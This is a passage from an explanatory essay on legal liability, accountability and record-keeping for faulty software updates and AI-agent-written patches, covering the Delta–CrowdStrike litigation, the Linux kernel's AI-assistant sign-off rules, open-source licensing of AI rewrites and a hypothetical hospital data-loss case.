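On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Her ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, refers to Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. She hasn't found that CrowdStrike was negligent, because at this stage a judge reads the allegations in the plaintiff's favour.

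News reports disagree about how much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike the judge allowed to proceed. ch-aviation reported that all of it went forward except two withdrawn claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices among the claims the judge dismissed.

CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that in the worst case, the contract would cap damages at what he expects to be a few million dollars, or roughly 1% of Delta's stated loss. No later ruling in the suit appears to be public, so more than two years after the failure, it is still unclear whether CrowdStrike will have to pay Delta anything near that loss.

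Passengers are in turn suing Delta over the disruption. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge revived some of their claims in January 2026 and blocked others. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal of help. The hospital in the example could end up in the same position, with the patient suing it and the vendor blaming its backups.

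So far, insurance seems to have provided money faster than the courts. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers paid for United's losses from the outage, and that United is suing an eighth for a $5 million share. That insurer responds that others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. A hospital should check whether its policy covers faulty updates as well as attacks.

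The Georgia case gives anyone who publishes patches a strong reason to test each update on a few real machines before releasing it. Testing this way costs almost nothing, and skipping it could turn an ordinary mistake into a claim of gross negligence, which a disclaimer or liability cap may not cover.

### Who signs for an agent's code

Courts take years, so a project also needs its own rule about who answers for a change. The Linux kernel requires every change to carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel's rules for AI assistants forbid agents from adding this line. A person must review the code, check that its licence is compatible, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the change. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

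This rule is sensible because it lets people use agents freely but ensures that maintainers always have someone to ask. It can't prove that the signer read or understood the code. It also relies on honesty, since a contributor can leave out the line that names the tool.

In the year to 29 July 2026, only 2.93% of 589,798 commits to the repositories behind the critical packages that Nesbitt tracks explicitly declared AI involvement. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from people declaring that a tool had helped them. The share of commits made under an agent's own name barely changed, from 0.40% of the total at the start to 0.41% at the end.

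The real share must be higher, because undeclared use can't be counted. Of the 353 repositories with an instruction file for coding agents, 125 had no declared AI commit all year. Some of these projects may never have used an agent, but that seems unlikely for all of them. A blog post from the software consultancy Scott Logic cites a study in which 95% of contributions were at least partly AI-generated, but only 29% of contributors said so.

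Failures are harder to trace when patches aren't labelled with the model that wrote them. If one model turns out to cut off long fields, maintainers will want to find every patch it wrote, but they won't be able to find the unlabelled ones.

### Who owns a rewrite

Anyone who publishes an agent's patched fork also needs the right to do so. This is straightforward if the original has an open-source licence, since the publisher can keep the licence and its copyright notices. But some abandoned packages have no licence. Their authors still hold the copyright, so publishing a fork without permission is legally risky even if the patch works.

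Rewrites are more contentious. In 2026 the chardet project, which makes a Python tool for detecting text encoding, used an AI agent to reimplement code licensed under the LGPL. The project wanted to avoid the licence's requirement that anyone distributing a modified version keep it under the same terms. Scott Logic reports that the code's author was unhappy about the rewrite.

Much of the argument was about whether the rewrite counted as a "clean-room" implementation. In a traditional clean room, one team describes how a program behaves, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from the description. An AI model has probably been trained on any popular open-source library, so it is poorly suited to be the second team. But copyright protects how code is written rather than what it does, and a model can produce code that looks nothing like the original.

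Someone who rewrites an abandoned library to make it safer can avoid most of this dispute by keeping the original licence. The chardet dispute arose because the project wanted different licence terms, which a security fix doesn't need.

A second problem is that the new code may have no copyright owner. US guidance quoted by Scott Logic excludes material "generated wholly by artificial intelligence" from copyright, and it is unclear how much human editing changes that. Scott Logic concludes that a project can't put an open-source licence on code it has no copyright in. That would also weaken the licence's disclaimer, because people could copy the code without accepting the licence. This mostly affects full rewrites, since a small patch leaves most of the human-written code in place.

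### Whether a named approver becomes a scapegoat

The kernel's rule puts one person's name on each change. Critics can reasonably argue that this makes the person a scapegoat. In the earlier example of quick reviews, a team skimmed 200 patches a week and approved 14 bad ones. If one of those harmed a patient, investigators would find the reviewer's name in the record, but not the name of the manager who allowed half an hour per patch. An organisation could even hire approvers mainly to have someone to blame, and keep the workload the same after dismissing one.

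If no particular person is responsible when a patch breaks something, each party can assume another is dealing with it. Suppose a patch shortens a hospital patient's allergy list, and a pharmacist notices on the third day. The hospital writes to the vendor, the vendor opens an issue on the fork, and the fork's volunteers assume the agent's operator is reading it. The damage continues for another eight days although several people know about it.

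Approvers could become scapegoats, which is mostly a reason to give them more power and protection. Naming someone makes sense if that person can refuse a patch without being punished, has enough time to examine the evidence, and can stop a rollout alone. An approver should answer for deciding that the evidence was good enough, not for every line the agent wrote. The organisation should pay for any damage and cover the approver's legal costs. The EU laws broadly fit this arrangement because they place the duties on the manufacturer, which is usually a company.

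An organisation that can't offer these conditions should instead record the name of the manager who chose to rely on automatic checks alone.

### Records for tracing and undoing a failure

When something goes wrong, people need to find out which change caused it, who else has that change, and how to restore what it damaged.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
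| Every component version in use, with dates | Vendor and hospital | The damage began with one update |
| Provenance record for each release | Publisher of the fork | The faulty file came from the official build and not from an attacker |
| Flaw report, model version, instructions and a log of the agent's steps | Operator of the agent | The agent chose 255 characters without looking at any real files |
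| Checks that ran, their inputs and their results | Operator of the agent | No test file had a field longer than 255 characters |
| Name of the approver and the evidence that person saw | Publisher of the fork | Nobody told the approver that the patch discarded text |
| Contact details of known users | Publisher and vendor | Which other hospitals need a warning |
| Dated backups of the data | Hospital | What the full allergy lists contained |

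The agent's log needs special care because nobody can recreate it later. Running the same model again may produce a different patch, and the model's developer may have withdrawn it by then. Logs can also contain passwords or patient data, which the operator should remove before sharing the logs.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years. The new Product Liability Directive generally gives injured people ten years to start a claim, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. Ten years is therefore a reasonable minimum for all these records except the backups, which the hospital may have to delete sooner for privacy reasons.

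Good records also help a vendor in court. If the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court will presume that its product was defective unless the vendor can prove otherwise.

Going back to the old version of the library would stop further damage to the hospital's files, but it would reopen the flaw and wouldn't restore the lost allergies. The hospital would have to identify every file saved during the eleven days, compare its allergy list with the last backup from before the update, and have a pharmacist check each difference, because some will be real changes to a patient's allergies. This might take a few days if the hospital has dated backups. Otherwise, staff would have to ask 400 patients what they are allergic to, and some wouldn't remember.
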